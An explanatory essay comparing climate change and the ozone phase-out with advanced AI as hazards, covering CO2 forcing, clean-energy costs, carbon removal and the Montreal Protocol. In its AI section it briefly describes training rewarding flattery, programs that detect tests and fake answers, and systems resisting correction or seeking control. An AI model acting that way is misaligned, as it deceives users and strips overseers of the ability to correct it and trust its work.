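# Fixed physical hazards and hazards that research might remove: climate change and advanced AI compared

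## What makes a hazard fixed or removable?

Climate change is the long-term warming of the Earth and the resulting changes in weather, ice and sea level. Most of the recent warming comes from carbon dioxide that people release by burning coal, oil and gas and by clearing forests. The newer worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is that companies will build systems more capable than people at most intellectual work, and that these systems will cause harm on a very large scale, either because someone misuses them or because they act against their developers' intentions.

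People who work on AI often compare it to climate change, because in both cases many firms and governments gain from carrying on while everyone bears the damage. The comparison is weaker when it comes to the source of the danger. Carbon dioxide traps heat because of its molecular structure, which no discovery will change. But engineers built AI systems and might be able to build them differently. If so, research could remove the danger from the systems themselves.

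A little bookkeeping makes the contrast more exact. Call a source of possible harm a hazard, as distinct from the harm itself. Then

$$\text{harm} = \text{amount of the activity} \times \text{harm per unit of the activity}.$$

A hazard is fixed if the laws of nature set the second factor, so research cannot lower it. It is removable if better design could bring the second factor close to zero.

### How much heat carbon dioxide traps

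The ground gives off heat as infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs some of it on the way out. Adding more of the gas raises the level from which that radiation finally escapes to space, and the air higher up is colder and radiates less. The Earth then loses less energy than it receives, and it warms until the two balance again. Climate scientists express the size of this push in watts per square metre and call it radiative forcing. The usual approximation appears in the IPCC's *The Scientific Basis* (2001) (the IPCC is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research):

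$$\Delta F = 5.35 \,\ln(C/C_0)$$

Here $C_0$ is the starting concentration of carbon dioxide and $C$ is the new one. If the concentration doubles, $C/C_0$ is 2, the natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, and the forcing is 5.35 × 0.693, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. The actual rise, from about 278 parts per million in 1750 to about 410 in 2019, gives a forcing of roughly 2.1 watts per square metre.

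Carbon dioxide's warming effect grows with the logarithm of its concentration, so going from 280 to 560 parts per million adds as much as going from 560 to 1,120. Calling the hazard "fixed" means that nature sets this curve, not that every tonne does equal harm. Wordsworth, Seeley and Shine (2024), in *Fermi Resonance and the Quantum Mechanical Basis of Global Warming*, traced the curve back to the molecule. Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared most strongly at about 20 terahertz, the frequency at which the molecule bends, and the absorption falls off exponentially on either side. Adding gas widens the band of frequencies at which the air is opaque, and because the fall-off is exponential, each doubling widens it by the same amount. The strength of the effect depends partly on the coincidence that one of the molecule's stretching vibrations has about twice the frequency of the bending one, and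 the two interact. All of this follows from the masses of the atoms and the stiffness of the bonds, which nobody can change.

The IPCC's current figure for a doubling is a little higher, at 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47 (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021, *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*). The difference comes from the method of calculation, not from any change in the gas. Smith, Nicholls and colleagues (2021), in the chapter's *Supplementary Material*, got 3.75 from newer fits to detailed radiation calculations and then added 5 per cent for the way the lower atmosphere adjusts before the surface warms.

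Climate scientists convert forcing into warming by dividing it by a feedback parameter, the number of extra watts per square metre that the Earth sheds for each degree it warms. The equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually bring. Forster and colleagues' best estimate is 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. Clouds contribute the most to the spread. Recent work has changed the estimates little. *Finite-Response Complementarity in Fluctuation Constraints on Climate Sensitivity* (2026), which combines the observed temperature record with climate models, gives a central value of 3.0°C and a 66 per cent interval of 2.17 to 3.83°C. *Statistical Noise and Missing Forcing Limit Estimates of Earth's Feedback* (2026) still uses the IPCC's likely range as its reference.

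Climate sensitivity is therefore uncertain but fixed. Research can narrow the estimate (Forster and colleagues report that the uncertainty about clouds has halved since the previous assessment), but it does not change how the climate responds. Successful research on AI design would change the size of the hazard, though it might leave everyone unsure how large the hazard was.

"Fixed" is still only an approximation. The constant 5.35 depends on the temperatures of the surface and the stratosphere as well as the properties of the molecule, and those temperatures change. He, Kramer and colleagues (2022), in *State-dependence of CO2 Forcing and its Implications for Climate Sensitivity*, calculated that the immediate forcing from a given proportional increase in CO2 is about 10 per cent larger today than in the mid-nineteenth century, mainly because the stratosphere has cooled. (The IPCC's own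 formulas give a change of only about 1 per cent, but they account for gas concentrations and not stratospheric temperature.) The simple formula also underestimates forcing at extreme concentrations, by about 10 per cent at 2,000 parts per million according to Etminan and colleagues (2016). The warming from a tonne of emissions also depends on how much of it forests and oceans absorb. Researchers in the 2025 Global Carbon Budget attributed 8 per cent of the rise in concentration since 1960 to climate change weakening those sinks, according to Technology Networks' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* (2025).

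These drifts mostly make matters worse, and none of them comes from research. He and colleagues raise one possibility that complicates a strict reading. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles warmed the stratosphere, and in many climate models the forcing from carbon dioxide briefly dipped. They suggest that deliberately adding particles that absorb sunlight to the stratosphere could repeat the effect. Engineers could perhaps modestly reduce the heat that carbon dioxide traps, but they would do it by altering the air around the gas, and the effect would last only as long as the particles did.

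### Four ways to respond

People can change how much carbon dioxide they emit, but not how the gas warms the planet. *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that Global Carbon Budget researchers expect fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes, the first annual drop since 2020. They expect total emissions to rise from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because emissions from peat fires and damaged forests more than cancel the drop.

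Restraint means doing less of the dangerous activity, or doing it more slowly. Part of the 2026 decline comes from involuntary restraint. War in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz drove up the price of oil, so people burned less of it, and emissions from oil are on course to fall by 1.9 per cent. Corinne Le Quéré, a climate scientist at the University of East Anglia, expects them to rebound when the tension eases. Restraint lowers the first factor in the formula for as long as people keep it up.

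Substitution replaces a dangerous thing with a safe one that does the same job. According to the same researchers, solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand.

Removal takes away a hazard's existing cause. Planting trees draws carbon dioxide out of the air, and so does turning plant matter into charcoal and storing it. Newer methods such as charcoal still remove very little. Julia Pongratz, a geographer in Munich, says in dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026) that a year of their use offsets about thirty minutes of the world's fossil emissions. That is a little over two million tonnes.

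Masking suppresses a hazard's effect but leaves its cause in place. Solar geoengineering would mask warming deliberately, and burning fuel already masks some of it by releasing fine particles that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. Forster and colleagues estimate that these aerosols had cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C by 2019, hiding part of the roughly 1.6°C of warming from long-lived greenhouse gases. The particles fall out of the air within days or weeks while the carbon dioxide stays, so cleaner air exposes the hidden warming. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster et al., 2026) puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and its pace at 0.27°C per decade, which it attributes partly to weaker aerosol cooling.

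Substitution complicates the idea of a fixed hazard. Harm per tonne of carbon dioxide is fixed, but harm per kilometre driven is not, because the carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product and a car can run on electricity from a wind turbine instead. Someone could therefore object that climate change is a removable hazard too, and that it contrasts with AI only because we measure harm per tonne rather than per kilometre. The Second Thoughts blog essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* comes close to this objection when it pairs better solar panels with techniques for making AI safe, as two kinds of innovation that make cutting back easier.

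The objection is partly right, because better design can reduce both hazards per unit of useful work. But a narrower difference remains. Coal plants are known to endanger the climate by emitting carbon dioxide, and anyone can check whether a wind turbine emits it too. AI developers have no equivalent source of danger that they can identify and leave out, because of how they make their systems.

### How an AI system gets its tendencies

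The AI systems that now cause the most worry grew out of large language models, which are programs that produce text. A model consists of a fixed procedure and a huge set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start as random values. During training, a computer takes a passage from a vast store of writing, uses the model to predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word), and compares the prediction with the real text. It then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the right word more probable. After a great many repetitions, the model can write, translate and program, because these abilities all help it predict text.

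Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers. They also ask people, or another model, which of two answers is better, and adjust the parameters to make answers like the preferred one more likely. They set tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing a program that must pass certain tests, and reinforce whatever led to success. Learning from scores in this way is called reinforcement learning.

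Some developers write long documents about how they would like their systems to behave, but they cannot write that behaviour directly into the parameters. They choose the text, examples and scoring used in training, which adjusts the parameters and so shapes the system's tendencies. If the scoring doesn't capture what the developers meant, the system can behave differently from what they intended. For example, training reinforces flattery if the judges like it, and if the score counts passed tests, training reinforces a program that detects the tests and fakes the answers as much as one that does the work.

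A system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. Flattering users and faking tests are minor cases. The larger fear is of a system that carries out long tasks by itself, has acquired an aim nobody intended, and is skilled enough to stop people from correcting it. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had this in mind when he called, in his Nobel *Banquet speech* (2024), for research on how to prevent such systems "from wanting to take control".

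Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Some researchers try to improve how the system's work is scored, so that the scores remain meaningful when the work is too long or difficult for a person to check. Others study the system's parameters to try to work out what they compute. Still others design tests to provoke bad behaviour before the public encounters it.

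For AI, the two factors might be the number of powerful systems that companies build and the chance that any one of them causes a catastrophe. Catastrophes do not add up as tonnes do, so the product needs adapting. If there are $n$ systems, and each independently has a probability $p$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n,$$

which for small values is close to $n \times p$. Suppose, purely for illustration, ten systems with a 1 per cent chance each. The total is about 9.6 per cent. Building five instead of ten brings it to about 4.9 per cent. Cutting the chance per system to 0.01 per cent, with all ten still running, brings it to 0.1 per cent. That is the attraction of a removable hazard. The assumption of independence is doubtful, however, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in the method could turn up in every system at once. Nor does anybody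 have a measured value of $p$ to set beside the IPCC's 3.93. Second Thoughts lists this among the ways in which AI is the harder problem: global warming is objectively measurable, and the risks of AI are not.

### Dice and recipes

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejects the idea that $p$ is a constant. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls people who thought of building AI as "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice, with some fixed, random probability of disaster". He writes instead that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, though never exactly zero.

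This is a developer's assertion, not a finding, and Amodei says the view led to the founding of his company, which would be hard to justify if the risk really were a roll of the dice. Showing that AI risk depends on human choices also wouldn't set it apart, because climate risk depends on them too. For that, Amodei needs the stronger claim that design choices can reduce the danger beyond what building less or building later would achieve. His own list mixes design with restraint, since it includes holding a model back, and elsewhere in the essay he argues for slowing the field.

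Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, saw a clearer remedy for climate change than for AI. In May 2023 he had just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, to speak freely about AI's risks. In Reuters' *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (2023), he said it was "very easy to recommend" that people stop burning carbon, after which things would eventually come right. For AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do". He thought a pause in development was unrealistic and wanted a lot of resources put into finding an answer. In the Nobel Prize's telephone interview *Geoffrey Hinton* (October 2024), he said that the climate remedy is known and only the political will is missing, but that he wished he had a simple recipe for AI and did not. He added that governments could force the big companies to spend far more on safety research.

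The two men's views are compatible. The climate remedy is easy to name because physics rules out making the gas harmless, so people have to emit less of it or take it back out of the air. That remedy is still hard to carry out, as people emit 43.3 billion tonnes of the gas a year. The remedy for AI is harder to name because making AI harmless has not been ruled out, but a hazard can be removable in principle while nobody knows how to remove it.

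The AI half of Hinton's argument has critics. Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that both problems now lack political will more than technical answers. Dahlgren relies mainly on a remark by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Five years earlier, Shlegeris had expected the problem to need some deep new insight; now he thinks about forty known measures, none of which seems that hard, would probably deal with much of it. Dahlgren does not reproduce the list of measures, so the remark is hard to assess. If Shlegeris is right, developers could already lower the second factor for AI a good deal but are not willing to. Hinton placed the field at an earlier stage. Asked about regulation in December 2024, he compared AI to the early days of climate change, when the first job was to find the cause and get scientists to agree on how to fix it (Kalvapalle,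 2024).

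## How much of the climate hazard can engineering take away?

Hinton's remedy for climate change is to stop burning carbon. In practice, most abatement, meaning cuts in greenhouse gas emissions at the source, consists of substitution, such as replacing a coal plant with a solar farm so that people still have electricity. According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary by Australia's national science agency, 40 economies significantly cut their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while their economies grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. Those 40 produce 26 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. Some may have made these cuts partly by moving factories abroad.

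### Cheaper clean energy

Between 2010 and 2024, the average cost of building a solar plant fell by 87 per cent, to $708 per kilowatt of capacity. The cost of its electricity, meaning lifetime spending divided by lifetime output, fell by 90 per cent, to $44 per megawatt-hour. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) calculated both figures, reported in PV Tech's *Solar PV and storage cost declines drive rapid fall in 'firm LCOE'*. The cost of solar electricity stayed flat in 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA*. Even so, more than 90 per cent of the large-scale renewable capacity that opened that year generated power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil plant.

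Solar panels generate nothing at night, so the price of storage matters too. Grid batteries cost $2,634 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 and $197 in 2024. In IRENA's survey of 2025 costs, Dardour and Zamora (2026) put large four-hour systems at about $140, roughly 95 per cent less than in 2010. The best plants that combine generation with storage now supply power around the clock for less than $85 per megawatt-hour, about twice the average cost of solar power without storage.

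Battery prices do not fall every year. Kothari reports in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* that the average price of battery packs across vehicles and storage rose 5 per cent to $117 per kilowatt-hour in 2026, as demand for grid storage soared and trade barriers increased. It was only the second rise since the research firm BloombergNEF began tracking prices in 2010. Packs still cost 92 per cent less than in 2010, after inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026).

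Dardour and Zamora estimate that renewable power avoided about 8.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. Without it, fossil emissions would have been more than a fifth higher. The estimate depends on a guess about which plants would have run instead. But large emissions remain. Business Today's *Global fossil CO₂ emissions to fall in 2026* (2026) gives projections for 2026 of 15.8 billion tonnes from coal, 12.6 billion from oil, 8.1 billion from gas and 5.1 billion from deforestation and other changes in land use. Coal emissions are still rising slightly.

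Cheap clean energy has not yet reduced total emissions, mainly because energy demand keeps growing. CSIRO reports that clean technology covers only two thirds of that growth, avoiding about 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions in 2026. It would have to expand about 1.5 times as fast just to hold emissions level. India's fossil emissions are on course to rise by 4.4 per cent this year.

IRENA's cost comparison also covers only new plants. A new solar farm may cost less than a new coal plant but more than running a coal plant that was paid for twenty years ago. The old plant's owners now pay only for fuel and wages, so they have little reason to close it until it wears out or a government makes it expensive to run.

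Some emissions do not come from energy. Cement makers heat limestone, which releases carbon dioxide from the rock, and a solar-powered kiln would release just as much of it. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 4 per cent of global emissions in 2023 to cement, mostly from this reaction. To avoid those emissions, builders would need a different material or manufacturers would have to capture the gas. Clean power would also not prevent peat fires in Southeast Asia, almost all of which people start.

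Substitution has so far flattened emissions but has not brought a lasting decline. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) reports that total emissions grew by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before, and concludes that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough to bring one about. Carbon dioxide is still accumulating in the atmosphere, where its concentration will reach 427.7 parts per million this year, 54 per cent above the pre-industrial level.

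### Taking carbon dioxide back out of the air

Cutting emissions to zero would stop adding to that stock but would leave the warming in place. Carbon dioxide keeps the temperature raised for thousands of years, as Edwards and colleagues explain, so the temperature stops rising only when

$$\text{emissions} - \text{removals} = 0.$$

Net zero means removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air for every tonne still emitted, so not every source has to close. If removals exceed emissions, the temperature can come down again.

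Planting trees is the oldest method of carbon removal. Farmers can also manage fields so that more carbon stays in the soil, and builders can store carbon in timber. Edwards and colleagues call these methods conventional. The novel methods include biochar, a charcoal that decays slowly once farmers dig it into the ground. In bioenergy with carbon capture and storage, operators burn plants that have taken carbon from the air to produce energy, then capture the carbon dioxide and pump it into deep rock. In direct air capture, fans move air past a chemical that binds carbon dioxide, and operators then make the chemical release the gas in concentrated form so they can bury it. Enhanced weathering speeds up a natural reaction by spreading crushed rock that combines with carbon dioxide.

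Capturing and burying the carbon dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust counts as abatement rather than removal, because it keeps new carbon dioxide out of the air without reducing the amount already there.

People now remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, equal to 5 per cent of emissions, and conventional methods account for 99.9 per cent of that. Global Carbon Budget reports that permanent deforestation released around 3.8 billion tonnes a year over 2016–25, and that new and restored forests took back about half of it.

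Estimates of the cost of removing a tonne of carbon dioxide run from under $10 to over $1,000. For most methods the upper estimate exceeds $200, well above the current price of emitting a tonne in carbon markets. *Costs and Potentials* (Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues, 2026) gives a range for capacity from less than 1 billion to several tens of billions of tonnes a year, depending on the method. Edwards and colleagues consider the low end, around 1 billion tonnes for most methods, more reliable.

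A remaining carbon budget is the amount people can still emit before warming reaches a given level. CSIRO lists budgets of 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. The 360 billion tonnes between the first two budgets would add 0.2°C, or 0.1°C for about every 180 billion tonnes. If removal works like emission in reverse, which is only roughly true, cooling the Earth by 0.1°C means removing 180 billion tonnes more than people emit. At today's rate of removal, that would take about 80 years even if all emissions had already stopped. At $200 a tonne, it would cost $36 trillion. At the present rate, people emit 180 billion tonnes in a little over four years by burning fuel and clearing land.

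Carbon removal at anything like its present scale cannot replace emission cuts. In the cheapest scenarios that meet the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which governments aim to hold warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, emission cuts provide at least 80 per cent of the reduction needed to reach net zero. An 80 per cent cut in today's emissions would still leave almost 9 billion tonnes a year, about four times what people now remove. In the most ambitious 1.5°C scenarios, removal reaches a median of 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050, but countries have pledged 3.6 billion. These scenarios also use removal to lower temperatures. Carbon Brief's *The current state of carbon dioxide removal around the world* (2026) explains that scientists expect warming to pass 1.5°C within the next decade, so the world could meet that target only by bringing warming back down to it.

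Novel carbon dioxide removal now stands at about 2 million tonnes and is growing by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate it would reach roughly 11 million tonnes in 2030. It would have to double every year to reach the 70 million tonnes in the ambitious scenarios. Developers' plans do not guarantee that growth, because developers have built only about 20 per cent of planned capacity in recent years.

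How long carbon stays stored matters as well as how much is stored. Trees hold carbon for decades or centuries, and a fire or a change of owner can release it. Carbon dioxide in well-chosen deep rock should stay there for more than ten thousand years. Some scientists argue that storage for less than 1,000 years cannot cancel fossil emissions, whose warming lasts for millennia. Others think shorter storage is worth using alongside longer storage, partly because it can help countries meet their emission targets. On the stricter view, hardly any of today's 2.2 billion tonnes cancels fossil emissions, even if the projects stored as much as they claimed.

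### Would it have been cheaper to wait?

If clean technology gets cheaper every year, it may make sense to postpone emissions cuts. In 1996 the climate scientist Tom Wigley, with Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds, argued that reaching a given concentration of carbon dioxide would cost less with later cuts. Early cuts or later, steeper ones can lead to the same concentration, but by the later date technology will have improved and many old power stations will have worn out anyway. Money not spent in the meantime can also earn a return. Suppose, with invented numbers, that avoiding a tonne costs $100 today and will cost $50 in twenty years. At 5 per cent interest, $19 set aside now grows into that $50, so waiting costs less than a fifth as much.

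Minh Ha-Duong, Michael Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade replied in 1997 that inertia and uncertainty change the answer. Inertia means that an energy system is expensive to change quickly, because a fast change scraps equipment early and requires factories and skills that do not yet exist. Suppose a country must cut emissions by 80 per cent within forty years. It must cut 2 percentage points a year if it starts now, or 4 points a year if it waits twenty years. If the yearly cost of disruption rises with the square of the speed, starting now costs 2² × 40 = 160 units in total and waiting costs 4² × 20 = 320.

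Uncertainty widens the cost gap between starting early and starting late. If scientists discover in year twenty that the cut has to be complete by year thirty, the early starter is halfway there and must now cut 4 points a year, which brings its total cost to 240 units. The late starter must make the whole cut in ten years, at 8 points a year, and pays 640. If scientists discover instead that the danger is small, the early starter will have wasted some money. The case for starting early is that slowing down after doing too much costs less than catching up after doing too little.

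Neither example explains why technology improves. Lawrence Goulder and Koshy Mathai found in 2000 that the cause affects when to cut emissions. If progress comes from research, it favours delaying some cuts, because a government can fund the research now and cut more once the results are in. If progress comes from building and using the technology, it can favour acting early, because manufacturers and installers learn from each solar farm how to make the next one cheaper.

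Learning by building does not always favour acting early. In the earlier example, avoiding a tonne costs $100 today, while waiting costs $19. Suppose that avoiding the tonne today also cuts the cost of avoiding each of 1,000 tonnes in twenty years' time by 10 cents. That future saving of $100 is worth about $38 now, so the early tonne has a net cost of about $62, and waiting is still cheaper. If the saving is 25 cents a tonne, it is worth about $94 now. The early tonne then has a net cost of about $6, and acting early is cheaper. The result depends on how much people learn by building and how much building will follow.

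Someone who waited from 2010 to 2024 to buy solar electricity would have paid about a tenth as much for it. But if everyone had waited, there would have been fewer factories making panels, and the price probably would not have fallen so far. Buyers still have an incentive to let others go first, which is a reason for governments to share the cost of early purchases.

It is harder to say how much of the fall in the cost of solar electricity came from research and how much from deployment. Panels, and the inverters that turn their output into the alternating current the grid uses, account for 55 per cent of the fall since 2010, according to TaiyangNews' *IRENA* (2025). This split by component does not separate the two causes, because a panel gets cheaper both when a laboratory finds a more efficient cell and when a factory doubles its output. The other 45 per cent comes from things like installation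 and project development. Those savings look more like the result of crews and developers learning on the job, though more efficient panels also help because they need less land and mounting.

BloombergNEF's *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025) attributes that year's 8 per cent fall in battery pack prices to too many factories, intense competition and a shift to a cheaper chemistry, lithium iron phosphate. The first two exist only because companies had already built for a mass market. Research produced the cheaper chemistry, but it lowered the average price because manufacturers adopted it on a large scale.

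This evidence favours early deployment over waiting, but it does not show exactly how much of the fall in cost came from deployment. Research is still necessary, since nobody can learn by building a technology that does not exist yet. Solar power was also chosen as an example after it had succeeded, and other technologies might have stayed expensive however many units people bought.

Novel carbon removal is at an early stage, as solar power once was, and nobody knows whether it will develop the same way. Edwards and colleagues consider learning by doing central to lowering its cost, but companies will build only if they expect somebody to pay. Microsoft has bought 82 per cent of the credits for novel removal, and it recently adjusted the pace of its purchases. Edwards and colleagues also warn that if countries delayed cutting emissions by ten years, temperatures would peak higher and meeting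 the Paris goal would take much more removal, possibly more than land, water and ecosystems could sustain.

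## How was the ozone hazard removed?

Governments agreed in a 1987 treaty to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of gases that destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and later agreed to end their production. They have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty, and people still have refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. Chemical companies have made far more progress in ending CFCs than clean power has in cutting the world's carbon emissions, which it has flattened but not yet brought down.

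CFCs were first developed to make refrigerators safer. Refrigerators in the 1920s used gases such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which could poison people when the pipes leaked. In 1928, Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, turned to CFCs while looking for a refrigerant that was neither poisonous nor flammable. CFCs were suitable because they react with almost nothing, but that stability later allowed them to damage the ozone layer.

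### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, about 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, so winds eventually carry them up to the ozone layer. There, strong ultraviolet light breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule, and two reactions follow:

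$$\text{Cl} + \text{O}_3 \rightarrow \text{ClO} + \text{O}_2$$

$$\text{ClO} + \text{O} \rightarrow \text{Cl} + \text{O}_2$$

The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. A loose oxygen atom then removes that oxygen from the chlorine, which leaves the chlorine free to react with another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it becomes part of a stable compound.

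Ozone loss is worst over Antarctica because of the cold. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and thin clouds form in the cold air. Stable chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles and release chlorine in a form that spring sunlight splits into atoms. Such weak light produces few loose oxygen atoms, so the second reaction above hardly runs. Instead, two ClO molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair, which frees the chlorine again. Most of the ozone in the lower stratosphere can disappear within weeks.

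Nobody can change these reactions, just as nobody can change how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. The harm from a tonne of CFCs is therefore fixed. Chemists removed the hazard by finding other substances that could cool a refrigerator, in the same way that a solar farm can replace a coal plant. CFCs were replaced faster and more completely than fossil fuels have been.

### From a warning to a treaty

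In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper arguing that CFCs would carry chlorine into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. Without measurements of ozone loss, they reasoned from laboratory reaction rates and from James Lovelock's finding that roughly all the CFC-11 (a common CFC) ever made was still in the air.

Governments restricted spray cans first, since they accounted for about half of American CFC use. Oregon banned CFC sprays in 1975, and the federal government banned most of them in 1978. Sweden, Norway and Canada imposed similar bans. These bans cost little, because manufacturers could switch to propellants such as butane, which were already on sale and cheaper. Refrigerators and air conditioners had no substitute ready.

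Du Pont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, started looking for a replacement in the mid-1970s. It had also promised publicly to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. By 1980 its chemists had several candidates, but these would have cost several times as much as CFCs and needed years of toxicity tests. Pressure to replace CFCs then eased, as Ronald Reagan won the presidency on a promise of less regulation and panels of the US National Academy of Sciences cut their estimate of the eventual ozone loss from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Du Pont wound down most of its search around 1981, since no customer would pay more for a replacement while CFCs remained legal.

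In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station fell steeply every spring. Nobody had predicted this "hole", because the computer models of the time left out reactions on cloud particles. The estimates of ozone loss, which had been falling in the early 1980s, had therefore missed the worst of the damage.

Du Pont restarted its search for substitutes in 1986 and that September supported an international limit on CFCs. It said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. On 16 September 1987, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years to comply. Members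 also agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so that a country could not profit by refusing to join.

Halving emissions would not have stopped chlorine from accumulating, because CFCs last for many decades. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculated that emissions had to fall by roughly 85 per cent to hold concentrations steady. The negotiators acted before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole. Research aircraft were flying into the hole from Chile as the talks ended. Their measurements tied the ozone loss closely to chlorine, but became public only after the talks.

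In early March 1988 Du Pont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFCs. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Nine days later Du Pont announced that it would stop making CFCs. In London in 1990 governments agreed to end CFC consumption in industrial countries by 2000 and set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for the phase-out in poorer ones. In Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

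### Did the substitutes come before the treaty?

If the substitutes were ready by 1987, research had made cuts cheap before governments committed to them. If they were not, governments committed first and the research followed. People cite the ozone case for both lessons, and AI policy could draw on either.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that Du Pont supported regulation out of commercial interest. CFCs had become a cheap commodity with thin profits and made up only about 2 per cent of the company's sales. Du Pont had also done more work on substitutes than most of its rivals. An international limit would push every customer towards newer, more expensive products that Du Pont was well placed to sell. This account fits the timing of the company's change of position in 1986. It fits the letter of March 1988 less well, since a company eager to sell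 substitutes had little reason to play down the evidence. Du Pont may have wanted a gradual limit and not expected events to move so fast.

Scott Barrett, an economist who studies treaties, puts more weight on the interests of governments. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), he cites US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. Cutting its own CFCs alone would have brought the country about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. These benefits stretch far into the next century and depend on the value set on a life, but even acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent, so the estimates could be well off and the cuts would still be worthwhile. The low cost, however, already assumed that industry would find reasonably priced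 substitutes.

Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, credits the treaty. In *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), he argues that negotiators deliberately set targets the industry did not yet know how to meet, and that the certainty of falling CFC sales made companies invest in alternatives. He is hardly a neutral judge of what his treaty achieved, but the order of events supports him on some points. Competing producers began a joint programme to test the toxicity of the leading candidates around the start of 1988, and large-scale production of HFC-134a, the main new refrigerant, started only around 1990.

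Eugenie Dugoua, an economist at the London School of Economics, looked for a wider pattern in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*. She counted the patents and scientific articles that mention CFC substitutes, and compared them with those that mention other hazardous air pollutants, which the protocol did not cover. The comparison matters because patenting and publishing grow over time anyway. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates

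$$\text{effect} = (S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}),$$

where $S$ is the yearly number of documents about substitutes and $C$ the number about the comparison chemicals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that documents about substitutes rise from 20 to 100 a year while those about the comparison chemicals rise from 20 to 30. The estimated effect is 70 documents a year, since 10 of the extra 80 would probably have appeared anyway.

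Dugoua found that work on substitutes increased sharply after 1987 relative to the comparison group. This counts against the view that the problem was technically solved before the diplomats met. It is harder to separate the treaty's effect from that of the discovery of the ozone hole two years earlier, because both gave companies reason to expect regulation. Anyone who lists CFC substitutes today knows which molecules succeeded, and that success may explain some of the later patents. Counting documents also does not measure how useful each one was.

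The two accounts are easier to reconcile if "substitute" is defined precisely, so that candidate molecules are distinguished from finished products. Du Pont had candidate molecules by 1980, but it had no tested products, factories to make them or compressors that could run on them, and it stopped working towards these when it no longer expected a market. The candidates probably made a 50 per cent cut acceptable in 1987. The cut then created a market, which led companies to develop the candidates into products, and those products made a complete phase-out acceptable in 1990 and 1992.

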